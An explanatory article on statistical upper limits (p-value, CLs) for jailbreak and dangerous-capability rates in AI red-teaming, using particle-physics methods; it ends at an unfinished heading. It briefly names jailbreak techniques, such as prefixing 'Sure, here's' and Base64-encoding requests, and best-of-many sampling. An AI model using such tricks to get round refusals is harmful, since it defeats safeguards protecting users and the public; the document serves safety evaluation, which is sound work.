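# CLs and p-value upper limits on jailbreak and dangerous-capability rates when the model fits poorly

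## Upper limits from counts, and what red-teaming counts

An upper limit is the largest value of a rate, or of an expected number of events, that a stated statistical procedure does not reject. Particle physicists report upper limits when they search for a rare process and see few or no events. Such a search can exclude rates above the limit, usually at 95% confidence, but it cannot show that the process never happens.

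Suppose testers make 500 attempts to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot and all 500 fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the testers want to know how high it could be. The answer depends on both the results and the statistical model of the attempts, and a model that fits badly can produce an upper limit far lower than the evidence supports.

### What a red team counts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI systems, this often means looking for inputs that cause bad behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to comply with a request it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of appending an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's"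 and rewriting the request in an encoding such as Base64. A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker.

The jailbreak rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the fraction of successes in a test is an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues add that this probability has a definite value only under a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker draws on and what resources the attacker has. The same system can therefore have different jailbreak rates under different threat models.

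A dangerous-capability rate is the probability that a system succeeds in one try at a hazardous task, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw. It has the same mathematical form as a jailbreak rate, but testers use it to learn whether the system can do the task at all. A system might refuse every plain request for an exploit and still be able to write one, so a low jailbreak rate is poor evidence of a low capability rate.

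Testers also have to define what counts as one attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer that the judge rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. It did not publish how many were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per answer.

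Two such rates can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that sampled 392 answers to each prompt and kept the most promising one for the judge. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the 392 is harmful is 98%, and both figures would be correct for the same prompt and system.

### The binomial and Poisson models

Let *n* be the number of attempts and *p* the probability that any one of them succeeds. Suppose *p* is the same for every attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution:

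P(*k* successes) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts succeed. When *n* is large and *p* small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same probabilities and needs only one parameter, the expected number of successes μ = *np*:

P(*k* successes) = μ^*k* · e^(−μ) / *k*!

Physicists mostly work with the Poisson form, because a collider has no fixed list of attempts. In *Statistics*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard reference for the field, Cowan and Lista (2025) treat the number of events a process yields in a fixed amount of collision data as Poisson, and the number of events with some property in a selected sample of known size as binomial. A red team that makes exactly 500 attempts is in the binomial case, though at low rates the two forms give nearly the same upper limit.

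Both models assume a constant rate and independence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where both assumptions hold by construction. It fixes a single prompt, samples the system's answer repeatedly, and puts limits on the probability that an answer is harmful. Each answer is a fresh random draw from the same distribution. Even here, the rate depends on the settings as well as the prompt. In the paper's example, there were no harmful answers at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) and four at a higher one.

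The limit they obtain covers one prompt, but evaluators usually want to draw a broader conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a system's performance on the questions in a test from its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The binomial model also applies to that broader universe if the testers draw their prompts from it at random and take one answer to each. Every attempt then has the same chance of success before the draw, even if some prompts are far easier to exploit than others.

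Few test sets are built that way. People write the prompts by hand or generate families of them from templates, and similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur also points out that zero harmful answers on test prompts, however many there are, puts no limit on the rate in real use unless some further assumption links the test prompts to those in real use.

### Limits from zero, one and two successes

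The zero-success limit takes three lines of algebra. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This number shrinks as *p* grows. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

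Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 attempts without a jailbreak, it gives a limit of 0.6%. Kaur calculates an exact limit of 0.57% for 520 prompts with no jailbreaks, 520 being the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test set. With none in 2,100 attempts, the limit falls to 0.14%. Halving the limit takes twice as many attempts without a jailbreak, and a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000.

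The rule reached AI testing from medicine, where Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later reminder for surgeons, cites that paper by its title, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read a statement such as "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients were followed, and for how long. The 3/*n* formula accounts only for the number of patients and assumes that everyone who suffered the effect would have been counted.

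When some attempts do succeed, the same reasoning applies to the probability of a count as low as the observed one or lower. The upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For binomial data this is the Clopper-Pearson limit. For a Poisson mean the equation is

e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μ^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05

and its solutions are the one-sided version of a classic interval due to the statistician Garwood. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compared Garwood's intervals with many rivals and recommends them. The table shows the limits that Cowan and Lista list for the smallest counts, converted into rates for an illustrative run of 500 attempts.

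| Successes seen | 95% upper limit on the expected number | As a rate in 500 attempts | Fraction seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.60% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.95% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.26% | 0.4% |

These limits put the whole 5% error probability on one side. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided interval, which reserves half of it for a lower limit, so their zero-event formula has 2.5% where the one above has 5%. For 500 clean attempts, this raises the upper limit from 0.60% to 0.74%. Either convention is defensible, but a reader comparing limits from two laboratories needs to know which one each used.

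### What the 95% refers to

Each of these limits is based on a p-value. The p-value of a hypothesis is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of data that fit it at least as badly as the observed data. If the jailbreak rate were 1%, all 500 attempts would fail with probability 0.99^500, about 0.7%, so the test rejects that rate. At a rate of 0.5% the probability is about 8%, so the test does not reject it. A p-value limit is found by running this test on every possible rate and excluding each one under which a count this low has a probability of 5% or less.

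This construction controls coverage, which is how often a procedure's interval contains the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Suppose the true rate is 0.6%. About 4.9% of runs of 500 attempts will produce no successes and give a limit of 0.597%, slightly below the true rate. Every other run will give a limit of at least 0.94%, so the coverage is 95.1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, even a run with no successes gives a limit above it, and the coverage is 100%. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage of exactly 95% is unattainable at most rates. Porter prefers methods whose coverage never falls below the stated level, even if it is sometimes higher.

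"95% confidence" describes the procedure used to calculate the limit. Cowan and Lista warn that a coverage probability has no meaning for one fixed interval, and that a p-value is not the probability of the hypothesis. A tester who reports a limit of 0.6% has not shown that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.6%, let alone that the system is 95% likely to be safe. Porter goes further and holds that a frequentist limit only describes the measurement, in effect restating that the count was zero. Responding to a draft, the physicist Cousins objected that such limits also support inferences. The dispute is partly about the word "inference", and neither side needs to treat the 95% as a degree of belief.

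To get a probability for the rate itself, an analyst has to start from a prior, a statement of which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, 500 clean attempts leave a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.60%, which happens to match the p-value limit. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the figure to 0.38%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions in this situation, and argue for a prior that openly uses whatever the analyst knows.

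An unsafe system can also produce a clean result by chance. Kaur calculates that a system that produces harm once in a thousand attempts will get through 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time. Over a million attempts, that system would produce about a thousand harmful answers.

Everything so far has assumed that the statistical model is right. Goodness of fit is how well the model as a whole agrees with the data, whatever value its parameters take. A red team might split its 500 attempts into ten batches of 50 and record ten successes. A constant rate predicts about one success per batch. If all ten occur in the same batch, the assumption of a constant rate or of independence is wrong, because the chance of this under both assumptions is less than one in a billion. Yet the upper limit uses only the total, so it is 3.4% whether the successes all occur in one batch or are spread evenly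 across the ten.

Cowan and Lista caution that a poor fit does not imply large statistical errors, because the usual error estimates assume the hypothesis is correct and leave out the error introduced when it is wrong. The fit is even harder to check when there are no successes, since ten batches with no successes are consistent with any sufficiently low constant rate and with many other models.

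### An unlucky count and a wrong model

A poor fit can arise in two ways. In the first, the model is correct and the count happens to be unusually low. Suppose that a judge sometimes flags harmless answers by mistake, and that the testers know from long experience to expect 2.5 such false flags in 500 attempts. In one run they get no flags at all. This is only a little unusual, since it happens about 8% of the time even if the system never yields to a jailbreak. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of flags from both sources together is 3.00. Subtracting the 2.5 expected false flags leaves 0.5 for real jailbreaks, a rate of 0.1%. With a judge that never made false flags, the same result would give a limit of 0.6%. The 0.1% limit is lower because the judge happened to make fewer false flags than expected, and the testers have learned nothing extra about jailbreaks. Cowan and Lista describe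 the same effect in particle searches, where data that fluctuate far below the expected background can give an anomalously low limit, and they present CLs, a modified p-value, as one remedy. The original procedure still has its stated coverage, because over many runs at least 95% of its limits lie above the true rate.

When the model is wrong, the limits lose their stated coverage. Suppose a fault in the testing script makes 400 of the 500 prompts return blank answers, which the judge marks as harmless. If the run is clean, meaning that no jailbreak succeeds, the testers report an upper limit of 0.6%, but the limit should be 3% because only 100 attempts were real. If the true rate is 2%, a clean run has a 13% probability, so a count of zero would not look strange. Over many repetitions with the same fault, the testers' "95%" limits would contain the true rate only about 5% of the time. Larger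 runs would not help. With 5,000 attempts and 4,000 blanks, the reported limit would be tighter and still wrong.

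## How a p-value limit gets stricter when the fit is poor

A p-value limit rejects a rate when the observed count is improbable at that rate. The count may be improbable because the rate is too high or because another part of the model is wrong, and the calculation does not distinguish between the two. If the data fit badly at every rate, the test rejects more rates than it otherwise would, which lowers the upper limit and can put it below zero.

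### A count far below the background

Suppose, as an illustration, that testers expect their judge to make 5 false flags in a run of 500 attempts, and that the run produces only one flag. Let *b* = 5 be this background and *s* the expected number of flags from real jailbreaks. The total follows a Poisson distribution with mean *s* + *b*, so the probability of at most one flag is

P(0 or 1) = e^(−(5 + *s*)) · (1 + 5 + *s*)

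As before, the test rejects every value of *s* for which this is 5% or less.

| Jailbreaks expected (*s*) | Flags expected in all | Probability of 0 or 1 flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.7% |

The test rejects every possible value for the expected number of jailbreaks, including zero, and larger values fit even worse. A quicker way to get the same answer is to subtract. After one event, the 95% upper limit on the expected total is 4.74, and subtracting the 5 events expected without any jailbreaks leaves −0.26. An expected number of jailbreaks cannot be negative, so the interval is empty.

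Taken literally, this result rules out every possible jailbreak rate. Either the judge happened to raise unusually few flags, or the background is not 5. With a background of 5 and no jailbreaks, a run has at most one flag only 4% of the time. Perhaps a software update has made the judge more careful, and it now averages 2 false flags per run. The probability of at most one flag without any jailbreaks is then 41%, and the limit should be 4.74 − 2 = 2.74 jailbreaks, a rate of 0.55%.

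Feldman and Cousins discuss the same problem in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, for an expected background of 3 and a count of zero. At their 90% confidence level, one interval in ten may miss the true value, and an experimenter who gets an empty interval knows it is one of the misses. They call it "not very comforting" that publishing this interval keeps the long-run coverage correct.

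Two flags would be more misleading than an empty interval, which at least looks wrong. The limit would be 6.30 − 5 = 1.30 jailbreaks, a rate of 0.26%. With a judge that never made false flags, testers would need about 1,150 attempts with no flags to reach that limit. The count would not look unusual, since a background of 5 alone produces two or fewer flags 12% of the time. But if the updated judge really averages 2 false flags, the correct limit is 0.86%, more than three times as high.

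With a background of 5, the probability of exactly one flag is 3.4% if *s* is zero and 2.2% if *s* is 0.5. That ratio, about 3 to 2, is very weak evidence for zero over 0.5. The test still rejects 0.5 at 95% confidence, mainly because one flag is a poor match for a background of 5 whatever *s* is. Feldman and Cousins build their intervals on ratios of this kind, and those intervals are never empty.

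### A negative measurement of a positive quantity

The effect is easier to analyze when the data are continuous. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) considers a quantity μ that cannot be negative, such as a mass. A reading *x* has a Gaussian distribution centered on μ, with a known standard deviation, taken here as 1. Readings can be negative even though μ cannot, and if μ is zero, half of them will be.

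A reading falls more than 1.64 below μ only 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is *x* + 1.64. A reading of 0 gives a limit of 1.64, and a reading of −1 gives 0.64. The interval is empty if the reading is below −1.64.

Cousins traces the problem to how the limit uses chi-square, the squared distance between reading and prediction in units of the standard deviation. For a one-sided 95% limit, analysts normally accept values whose chi-square is up to 2.70 above the minimum, which is the chi-square of the best fit. The limit *x* + 1.64 instead requires the whole chi-square to be at most 2.70. For a reading of −1, the best allowed prediction is μ = 0, which already has a chi-square of 1, so chi-square can rise by only 1.70. This puts the upper limit at 0.64, where chi-square is 1.64², or 2.70. Measuring the 2.70 from the minimum would give a limit of 0.92.

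Cousins describes this as coupling goodness of fit with interval estimation. Interval estimation assumes that the model is true and looks for the parameter values most consistent with the data. For a reading below −1.64, a 95% goodness-of-fit test rejects the whole model, which leaves an empty set of parameter values. Cousins finds the empty set a "somewhat useless" answer when the question is which values are most consistent with the data.

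A limit can still take into account how low the reading is. Cousins cites the statistician Leon Gleser, who argued that if the standard deviation is known exactly, a more negative reading should lead to a tighter limit. The limit measured from the minimum also tightens, from 1.64 at a reading of 0 to 0.92 at −1 and 0.42 at −3. Anyone who finds 0.42 too strict probably doubts the stated precision of the instrument. Several statisticians in that exchange recommended including this doubt in the model as an uncertainty on the standard deviation. In the red-team example, the testers would include an uncertainty on the judge's false-flag rate, which they do not know exactly.

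### Betting against a 95% limit

Cousins uses a betting game, adapted from a 1959 paper by the statistician Robert Buehler, to argue that the limit *x* + 1.64 is flawed even though it has exactly 95% coverage. Peter repeats an experiment many times and announces after each reading that μ is at most *x* + 1.64. Since 95% of these announcements are true, he should be willing to offer 19-to-1 odds to anyone who bets that a given one is false. Paula sees the same readings and knows no more about μ than he does, but she can choose when to bet.

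She bets only when the reading is below −1.64. Peter then asserts that μ is less than a negative number, which is impossible, so she wins every time.

Paula can make money without such absurd cases. If she bets whenever the reading is negative, she wins at least 10% of her bets, and at 19 to 1 she needs only 5% to break even. When μ is zero, half the readings are negative and the limit fails for the 5% of readings below −1.64, so she wins a tenth of her bets. For any larger μ she wins more often. She still profits on average if she bets on every reading below 0.7, including many that look ordinary. Peter's announcements are true for at most 93.4% of those readings, which corresponds to fair odds of about 14 to 1.

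Paula can win even though the limits have 95% coverage, because coverage is an average over all readings. When μ is zero, half the readings are negative. The limits from those readings are right 90% of the time and the limits from positive readings are always right, so the average is 95%. But someone who has just obtained a negative reading knows that their limit comes from the less reliable group.

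The statistician Ronald Fisher called such a group of results a recognizable subset, and argued that an experimenter should judge a result by the subset it falls in. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, judged a procedure by how it performs over all possible results. Cousins illustrates the conflict with two readings drawn at random from an interval of length 1 centred on μ. If the readings are 0.51 and 1.49, μ must lie between 0.99 and 1.01. If they are 0.99 and 1.01, μ could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.49. Some procedures designed for the best long-run performance report the same confidence interval in both cases.

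Physicists have tried to fix the limit by adding a floor. One old practice was to treat every negative reading as zero, so the limit never fell below 1.64. One version of the power-constrained limit, proposed in 2011, had a floor of 0.64. A limit with a floor is always correct when μ is at or below the floor, so Paula can no longer be certain of a profit. Cousins regards this as a technical escape. When μ is large enough for the limit to have exactly 95% coverage, the limit is still correct less than 95% of the time after low readings.

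The same would happen in a betting game on the red-team count. With an expected background of 5 flags, someone who bets against the testers' limit only after runs with at most one flag wins every bet. Readers of a red-team report can use Paula's strategy if they know the count and the expected background. If they have only the limit, they cannot tell whether it is low because the system is safe or because the run happened to produce few flags.

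### Ten groups and one rate

Most red-team data come in groups, such as attack methods or topics, and a poor fit can show up as disagreement between the groups. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts in ten groups of 1,000 and see 200 successes, an overall rate of 2%. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the groups' rates should scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate is smaller by a factor of √10, about 0.14 points.

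For any proposed rate *p*, chi-square adds up the squared distances between *p* and the ten group rates, each measured in units of 0.44 points. It splits into two parts:

χ²(*p*) = χ²min + ((*p* − 2%) / 0.14%)²

The minimum, χ²min, measures how much the groups disagree with one another and does not depend on *p*. The other term measures how far *p* is from the best-fitting rate of 2%.

For ten independent measurements, χ²(*p*) exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time if *p* is the true rate. One 95% interval therefore includes every rate whose chi-square is at most 18.3, and it extends √(18.3 − χ²min) standard errors either side of 2%. Another includes every rate whose chi-square is within 3.84 of the minimum, which is the distance Cowan and Lista list for one fitted parameter at 95% confidence. That interval extends √3.84 = 1.96 standard errors either side of 2%.

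| Minimum chi-square | Probability of a fit this poor or worse | Absolute cut at 18.3 | Cut at 3.84 above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44% | 3.05 standard errors (±0.43 points) | 1.96 standard errors (±0.27 points) |
| 17 | 4.9% | 1.14 standard errors (±0.16 points) | 1.96 standard errors (±0.27 points) |
| 20 | 1.8% | empty | 1.96 standard errors (±0.27 points) |

The minimum averages 9 when one constant rate is correct, and at that value the absolute cut gives the wider interval. That interval shrinks as the groups disagree more. Its upper end is 2.43% at a minimum of 9 but 2.16% at a minimum of 17. The testers appear to know the rate more precisely because their data fit a single rate less well. If the minimum exceeds 18.3, the cut excludes every constant rate.

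When the rate is constant, both methods have 95% coverage. The absolute cut produces its narrowest intervals when the fit is worst. Its intervals are narrower than the other method's whenever the minimum exceeds about 14.5, which happens in 11% of experiments if the rate is constant and more often if it is not.

The cut above the minimum avoids this shrinkage, but it does not correct a wrong model. Cowan and Lista warn that error bars that are too small raise chi-square and also reduce the quoted error on the fitted parameter. Suppose some groups contain easier prompts than others, so that group rates scatter by 0.88 points instead of 0.44. The average minimum rises from 9 to 36, and the true standard error of the overall rate is 0.28 points. The cut above the minimum still gives an interval of ±0.27 points, which contains the true overall rate only about 67% of the time. With the absolute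 cut, 87% of intervals are empty and only 8% contain the true rate. Neither cut widens the interval to allow for the poor fit; that takes a separate step.

### Accepting points by their individual fit

Physicists face the same choice when they test theories with several adjustable parameters. *HiggsSignals-2* (Bechtle, Heinemeyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that compares a theory's predictions for the Higgs boson with measurements and returns a chi-square. Bechtle and colleagues recommend finding the best-fitting point, carefully checking its goodness of fit, and then drawing the allowed region from differences in chi-square. They advise against calculating the goodness of fit at each combination of parameter values and treating the acceptable ones as the allowed region.

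Their main reason is that a region based on individual fits depends on how finely the experimenters divided their data. Splitting a measurement into many smaller ones adds random scatter that does not depend on the theory. If the pieces agree with one another, the overall fit looks better on average, and the scatter can hide a real conflict between theory and data. With an absolute cut, the 10,000 attempts give an interval of ±0.27 points as a single group, ±0.43 points as ten groups with a typical minimum, and ±0.57 points as forty groups of 250. Splitting the attempts adds no information about the overall rate, and a cut above the minimum gives ±0.27 points in every case.

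So an absolute cut can be too lenient as well as too strict. Acanfora, Baker and colleagues (2026) give an example of the lenient case in *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics*. Established physics predicts 11 events in one bin and 14 in another, while a new theory predicts 15 and 22. They calculate whether a future experiment that recorded exactly 11 and 14 events would exclude the new theory.

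A goodness-of-fit test uses only the new theory and the data. It adds up the theory's probabilities for every pair of counts that is no more likely than (11, 14). This gives a p-value of 0.15, which is too high to exclude the theory at the 95% level. The sum includes pairs with far more events than the theory predicts, which established physics would explain even less well.

A hypothesis test also uses the rival prediction. It ranks each pair of counts by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability under one theory divided by the probability under the other, and adds up only the pairs that favour established physics at least as strongly as (11, 14) does. The p-value is then 0.019, and the test excludes the new theory. The usual chi-square formula, which is a rough calculation, gives 3.98 in both tests, but the corresponding p-value is 0.14 in the goodness-of-fit test and 0.023 in the hypothesis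 test. Acanfora and colleagues recommend hypothesis tests for projecting what an experiment could exclude, and acknowledge that some of their earlier papers took the wrong approach.

The hypothesis test has a weakness too, because it compares only the theories it is given and can miss that none of them fits the data. If the two bins had contained 1 and 25 events, the low first count and the high second count would roughly cancel in the likelihood ratio. The p-value for the new theory would be about 0.11, so the test would not exclude it. But the probability of at most one event in the first bin is about 1 in 5,000 under established physics and 1 in 200,000 under the new theory, so a goodness-of-fit test would reject both.

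Bechtle and colleagues describe a related case where a test of overall fit is appropriate. Some theories of new physics include the established theory as a special case, in which the new particles are too heavy to have any effect. Physicists usually reject the established theory only if its p-value is below about 3 in 10 million, but they reject a new theory if its p-value is below 5%. If the established theory fits the data moderately badly, with a p-value such as 1%, a comparison between the two can never reject the new theory, because the new theory can always fit at least as well. Only a test of the new theory's overall fit can count against it. Red-teamers who compare one constant rate with another are in a similar position, because some constant rate will always fit best, even if the success rate was never constant.

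### Describing a count or inferring a rate

Porter sees no defect in negative and empty results, because he treats a frequentist interval as a description of the measurement. If the count is 1 and the expected background is 5, then 1 − 5 = −4 accurately describes what happened, and an upper limit of −0.26 is another way to express it. He writes that such limits are "performing as designed". He advises against cutting them off at zero because that hides how low the count was.

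Porter (2025), in *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins*, argues that the difference between the count and the background, *n* − *b*, keeps all the information the count contains about the signal. Replacing negative differences with zero loses some of it. With a background of 5, for example, counts of 1, 3 and 5 all give zero. This matters when someone combines several runs. With the same background and no jailbreaks, the difference averages zero over many runs, but it averages 0.88 if negative values are set to zero. A reader who pools those runs would infer a jailbreak rate of nearly 0.2% for a system that has none.

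Porter accepts reporting a low measurement as −2 ± 1 even when the true value must be positive. He infers from it that the true value is probably not much above zero, and concedes that "probably" is vague without a prior. To say how large the true value might be, he refers the reader to Bayesian methods, in which the prior gives impossible values zero probability. He also considers upper limits alone less informative than two-sided intervals.

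Cousins (2025), in *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"*, accepts that *n* − *b* can be negative and that experimenters should report it, but he objects to treating a negative number as an estimate of the signal. The model adds two separate processes, signal and background, and neither can produce a negative average number of events. When the count is below the background, the best estimate of the signal that the model allows is therefore zero. He also expects readers who want an upper limit to ignore Porter's distinction, use the upper end of the interval as the limit, and discard the negative part. For some counts the whole interval is negative, so this would leave them with no interval.

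Cousins's prediction seems right for red-teaming. A developer deciding whether to release a system wants to know how often it will produce harmful answers, and will read "at most 0.26%" as a statement about the system. Porter himself treats such a statement as an inference, which a p-value limit alone does not supply. His argument still gives testers a good reason to report both the count and the expected background, and Cousins agrees that they should. A reader who sees "2 flags, 5 expected" can ask whether the judge has changed before relying on the limit.

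## What the CLs method corrects and what it leaves

A developer who reads "2 flags, 5 expected" will still want an upper limit, but the p-value limit of 1.30 jailbreaks is hard to trust. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had the same problem in the 1990s when they searched for the Higgs boson with the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP). Their CLs method divides the p-value by the probability that background alone would give a count this low or lower, which is small when the count is well below the expected background.

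### A method from the Higgs searches

LEP would have produced fewer Higgs bosons the heavier they were, and almost none above a certain mass. A search could not test such a mass, because the data would look the same with or without the boson. A p-value test at the 5% level still rejects such a mass in about 5% of experiments, when the background happens to be low. Cowan (2025), in *CLs, Power-Constrained Limits, etc*, gives the example of a Higgs mass of 1,000 TeV, thousands of times beyond LEP's energy. *HiggsBounds* (2008), which describes a program for checking new theories against collider limits, gives the risk of rejecting a signal that the search cannot test as the reason for using CLs.

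Alex Read, a physicist at the University of Oslo, and others developed the method. In a lecture, Read (2013) describes how it became established in DELPHI, one of LEP's four experiments. The physicists eventually combined the results of all four, with data from roughly ten collision energies and eight kinds of search. They also had to agree on what a limit means. *CERN Higgs searches* (Murray, 2000) lists a requirement that both frequentists and Bayesians could accept the result.

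The formula is

CLs = CLs+b / CLb

The numerator, CLs+b, is the ordinary p-value, the probability that signal and background together give data no more signal-like than the observed data. CLb is the probability that background alone gives such data. LEP analyses such as *Flavour Independent hA Search and Two Higgs Doublet Model Interpretation* excluded a signal at 95% confidence when CLs was below 0.05.

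The physicists used the likelihood ratio of signal plus background to background alone to rank how much data look like a signal. For a single count *n*, this ratio is e^(−*s*) · (1 + *s*/*b*)^*n*. Each extra event multiplies it by the same factor, so ranking results by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the count. To combine several searches, physicists multiply their ratios, which gives more weight to events from searches with little background. A red team could do the same with groups of prompts. If the signal is one expected jailbreak per group, a flag multiplies the ratio by 11 in a group with 0.1 expected false flags, but by only 1.2 in a group with 5.

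### The counting case

Take again the illustrative run of 500 attempts with 5 expected false flags and one actual flag. CLs is the probability of at most one flag with the signal, divided by the same probability without it:

CLs = e^(−(5 + *s*)) · (1 + 5 + *s*) / [e^(−5) · (1 + 5)] = e^(−*s*) · (1 + *s*/6)

CLs falls to 0.05 at *s* = 3.45, so the upper limit is 3.45 jailbreaks, a rate of 0.69%. The p-value test rejected every possible rate for the same run. When *s* is zero, CLs is 1 whatever the data, so the method can never exclude a jailbreak rate of zero. It also avoids excluding signals too small to detect. If *s* is 0.05, a run has at most one flag 3.9% of the time, so the p-value test rejects that signal. Background alone gives at most one flag 4.0% of the time, so CLs, the ratio of the two, is 0.96 and the signal is not excluded.

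The physicist Günter Zech had derived the same formula for counts in 1989 with a more intuitive argument. A run with one flag in total cannot have had more than one false flag, so Zech considered only runs with at most one false flag. With a background of 5, one-sixth of these runs have no false flag and five-sixths have exactly one. If there is no false flag, the total is at most one when there is at most one jailbreak, which has probability e^(−*s*) · (1 + *s*). If there is one false flag, there must be no jailbreaks, which has probability e^(−*s*). The weighted average of these probabilities is e^(−*s*) · (1 + *s*/6), the same as CLs.

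With no flags, the background cancels:

CLs = e^(−(*s* + *b*)) / e^(−*b*) = e^(−*s*)

The limit is therefore 3.00 jailbreaks, or 0.60%, for any background. This is reasonable if the judge works as the testers assume, because a run with no flags contained no flagged jailbreaks, however many false flags might have occurred.

The table gives the limits for a background of 5. Two flags now give a limit of 0.80%, where the p-value limit was 0.26%.

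| Flags seen | CLb | P-value limit on jailbreaks | CLs limit on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | empty | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.0% | empty | 3.45 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.30 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.75 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 62% | 5.51 | 6.33 |

If the judge never makes false flags, *b* is zero. Background alone then always gives a count of zero, so CLb is 1 and CLs equals the ordinary p-value. Red teams that check every flag by hand and discard the false ones therefore get the same limit from both methods. If a faulty script returns 400 blank answers out of 500, or if the judge stops detecting harm, CLs still gives a limit of 0.60% for a run with no flags.

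### Data below expectation

When the model is right, CLs upper limits lie above the true rate more often than their stated confidence level implies. With one flag observed and an expected background of 5, the p-value must fall to 0.2% for CLs to reach 5%. *Frequentist limit setting in effective field theories* (2015) explains that physicists intended this caution for data that fit neither background alone nor signal plus background, so CLs limits should not be expected to have the stated coverage.

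In the example, the CLs limit has 100% coverage for any true signal below 3.00 jailbreaks, because no run gives an upper limit below 3.00. Coverage is 99.0% if the true signal is 5 and 96.3% if it is 10. This extra coverage makes it harder to exclude rates above the true one. For a system that never yields to a jailbreak, CLs excludes a rate of 1% in 27% of runs, compared with 44% for the p-value limit.

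CLs limits still tighten as the data fall below expectation. After a single flag, the limit is 4.74 jailbreaks with no background, 3.82 with a background of 2 expected false flags, 3.45 with a background of 5 and 3.25 with a background of 10. With no background, the flag must be a real jailbreak. As the background grows, the flag is more likely to be false, and the limit approaches 3.00. This reasoning is sound if the testers have estimated the background correctly, but if their estimate is too high, they may be dismissing real jailbreaks as false flags.

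Suppose an updated judge averages 2 false flags per run while the testers still assume 5, and the true jailbreak rate is 1%, or an average of 5 jailbreaks per run. The CLs limit is too low whenever there are three flags or fewer, which happens in 8% of runs, so its coverage is 92%. The p-value limit is also too low with four flags, so it fails in 17% of runs and its coverage is 83%. If the testers assumed the correct background of 2 false flags, CLs coverage would be about 97%.

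The CLs limit can never fall below 3.00 for counts, but it has no such floor for Gaussian readings of a quantity that cannot be negative. With a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 0 gives a CLs limit of 1.96. At a reading of −1, CLb is 15.9%, so the p-value has to fall to 0.79%. It reaches that value 2.41 above the reading, which puts the limit at 1.41. At a reading of −3, the limit is 0.82.

If the true value is zero, a reading of −3 or lower has a probability of only 0.13%, which should make an experimenter suspect the instrument. If the instrument's standard deviation were really 2, such a reading would be unremarkable, and the correct CLs limit would be 2.42, about three times the reported limit. So CLs prevents the impossible limits that a poor fit can produce, but it can still give a limit that is too low when the model is wrong.

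### Why CLb belongs beside the limit

If two red teams each make 500 attempts and see no flags, both report a CLs limit of 0.60%, even if the first team's judge never makes false flags and the second team's judge is expected to make 10. CLb is 1 for the first team, because background alone always gives zero flags. For the second team it is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so a working judge would produce such a run about once in 22,000. A broken judge or script is a much more likely explanation, but a reader who sees only the limit has no reason to suspect one.

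Porter objects to CLs in general because dividing by CLb, which protects small signals when the fit is poor, also hides the poor fit from a reader who sees only the limit. A poor fit is itself an important part of the result, so Porter prefers the ordinary p-value limit as a description of the measurement. Testers can answer much of this objection by reporting CLb beside the CLs limit, which takes no extra work because they have already calculated CLb.

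A low CLb can occur by chance even when the model is right. In a hundred runs with an expected background of 5 flags, about four should have at most one flag. A normal CLb can also occur when the model is wrong, because CLb, like the limit itself, depends only on the total number of flags. It is the same whether the flags are spread across batches or all came from one. If there is no background, CLb is always 1 and cannot reveal any fault.

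### Feldman-Cousins intervals

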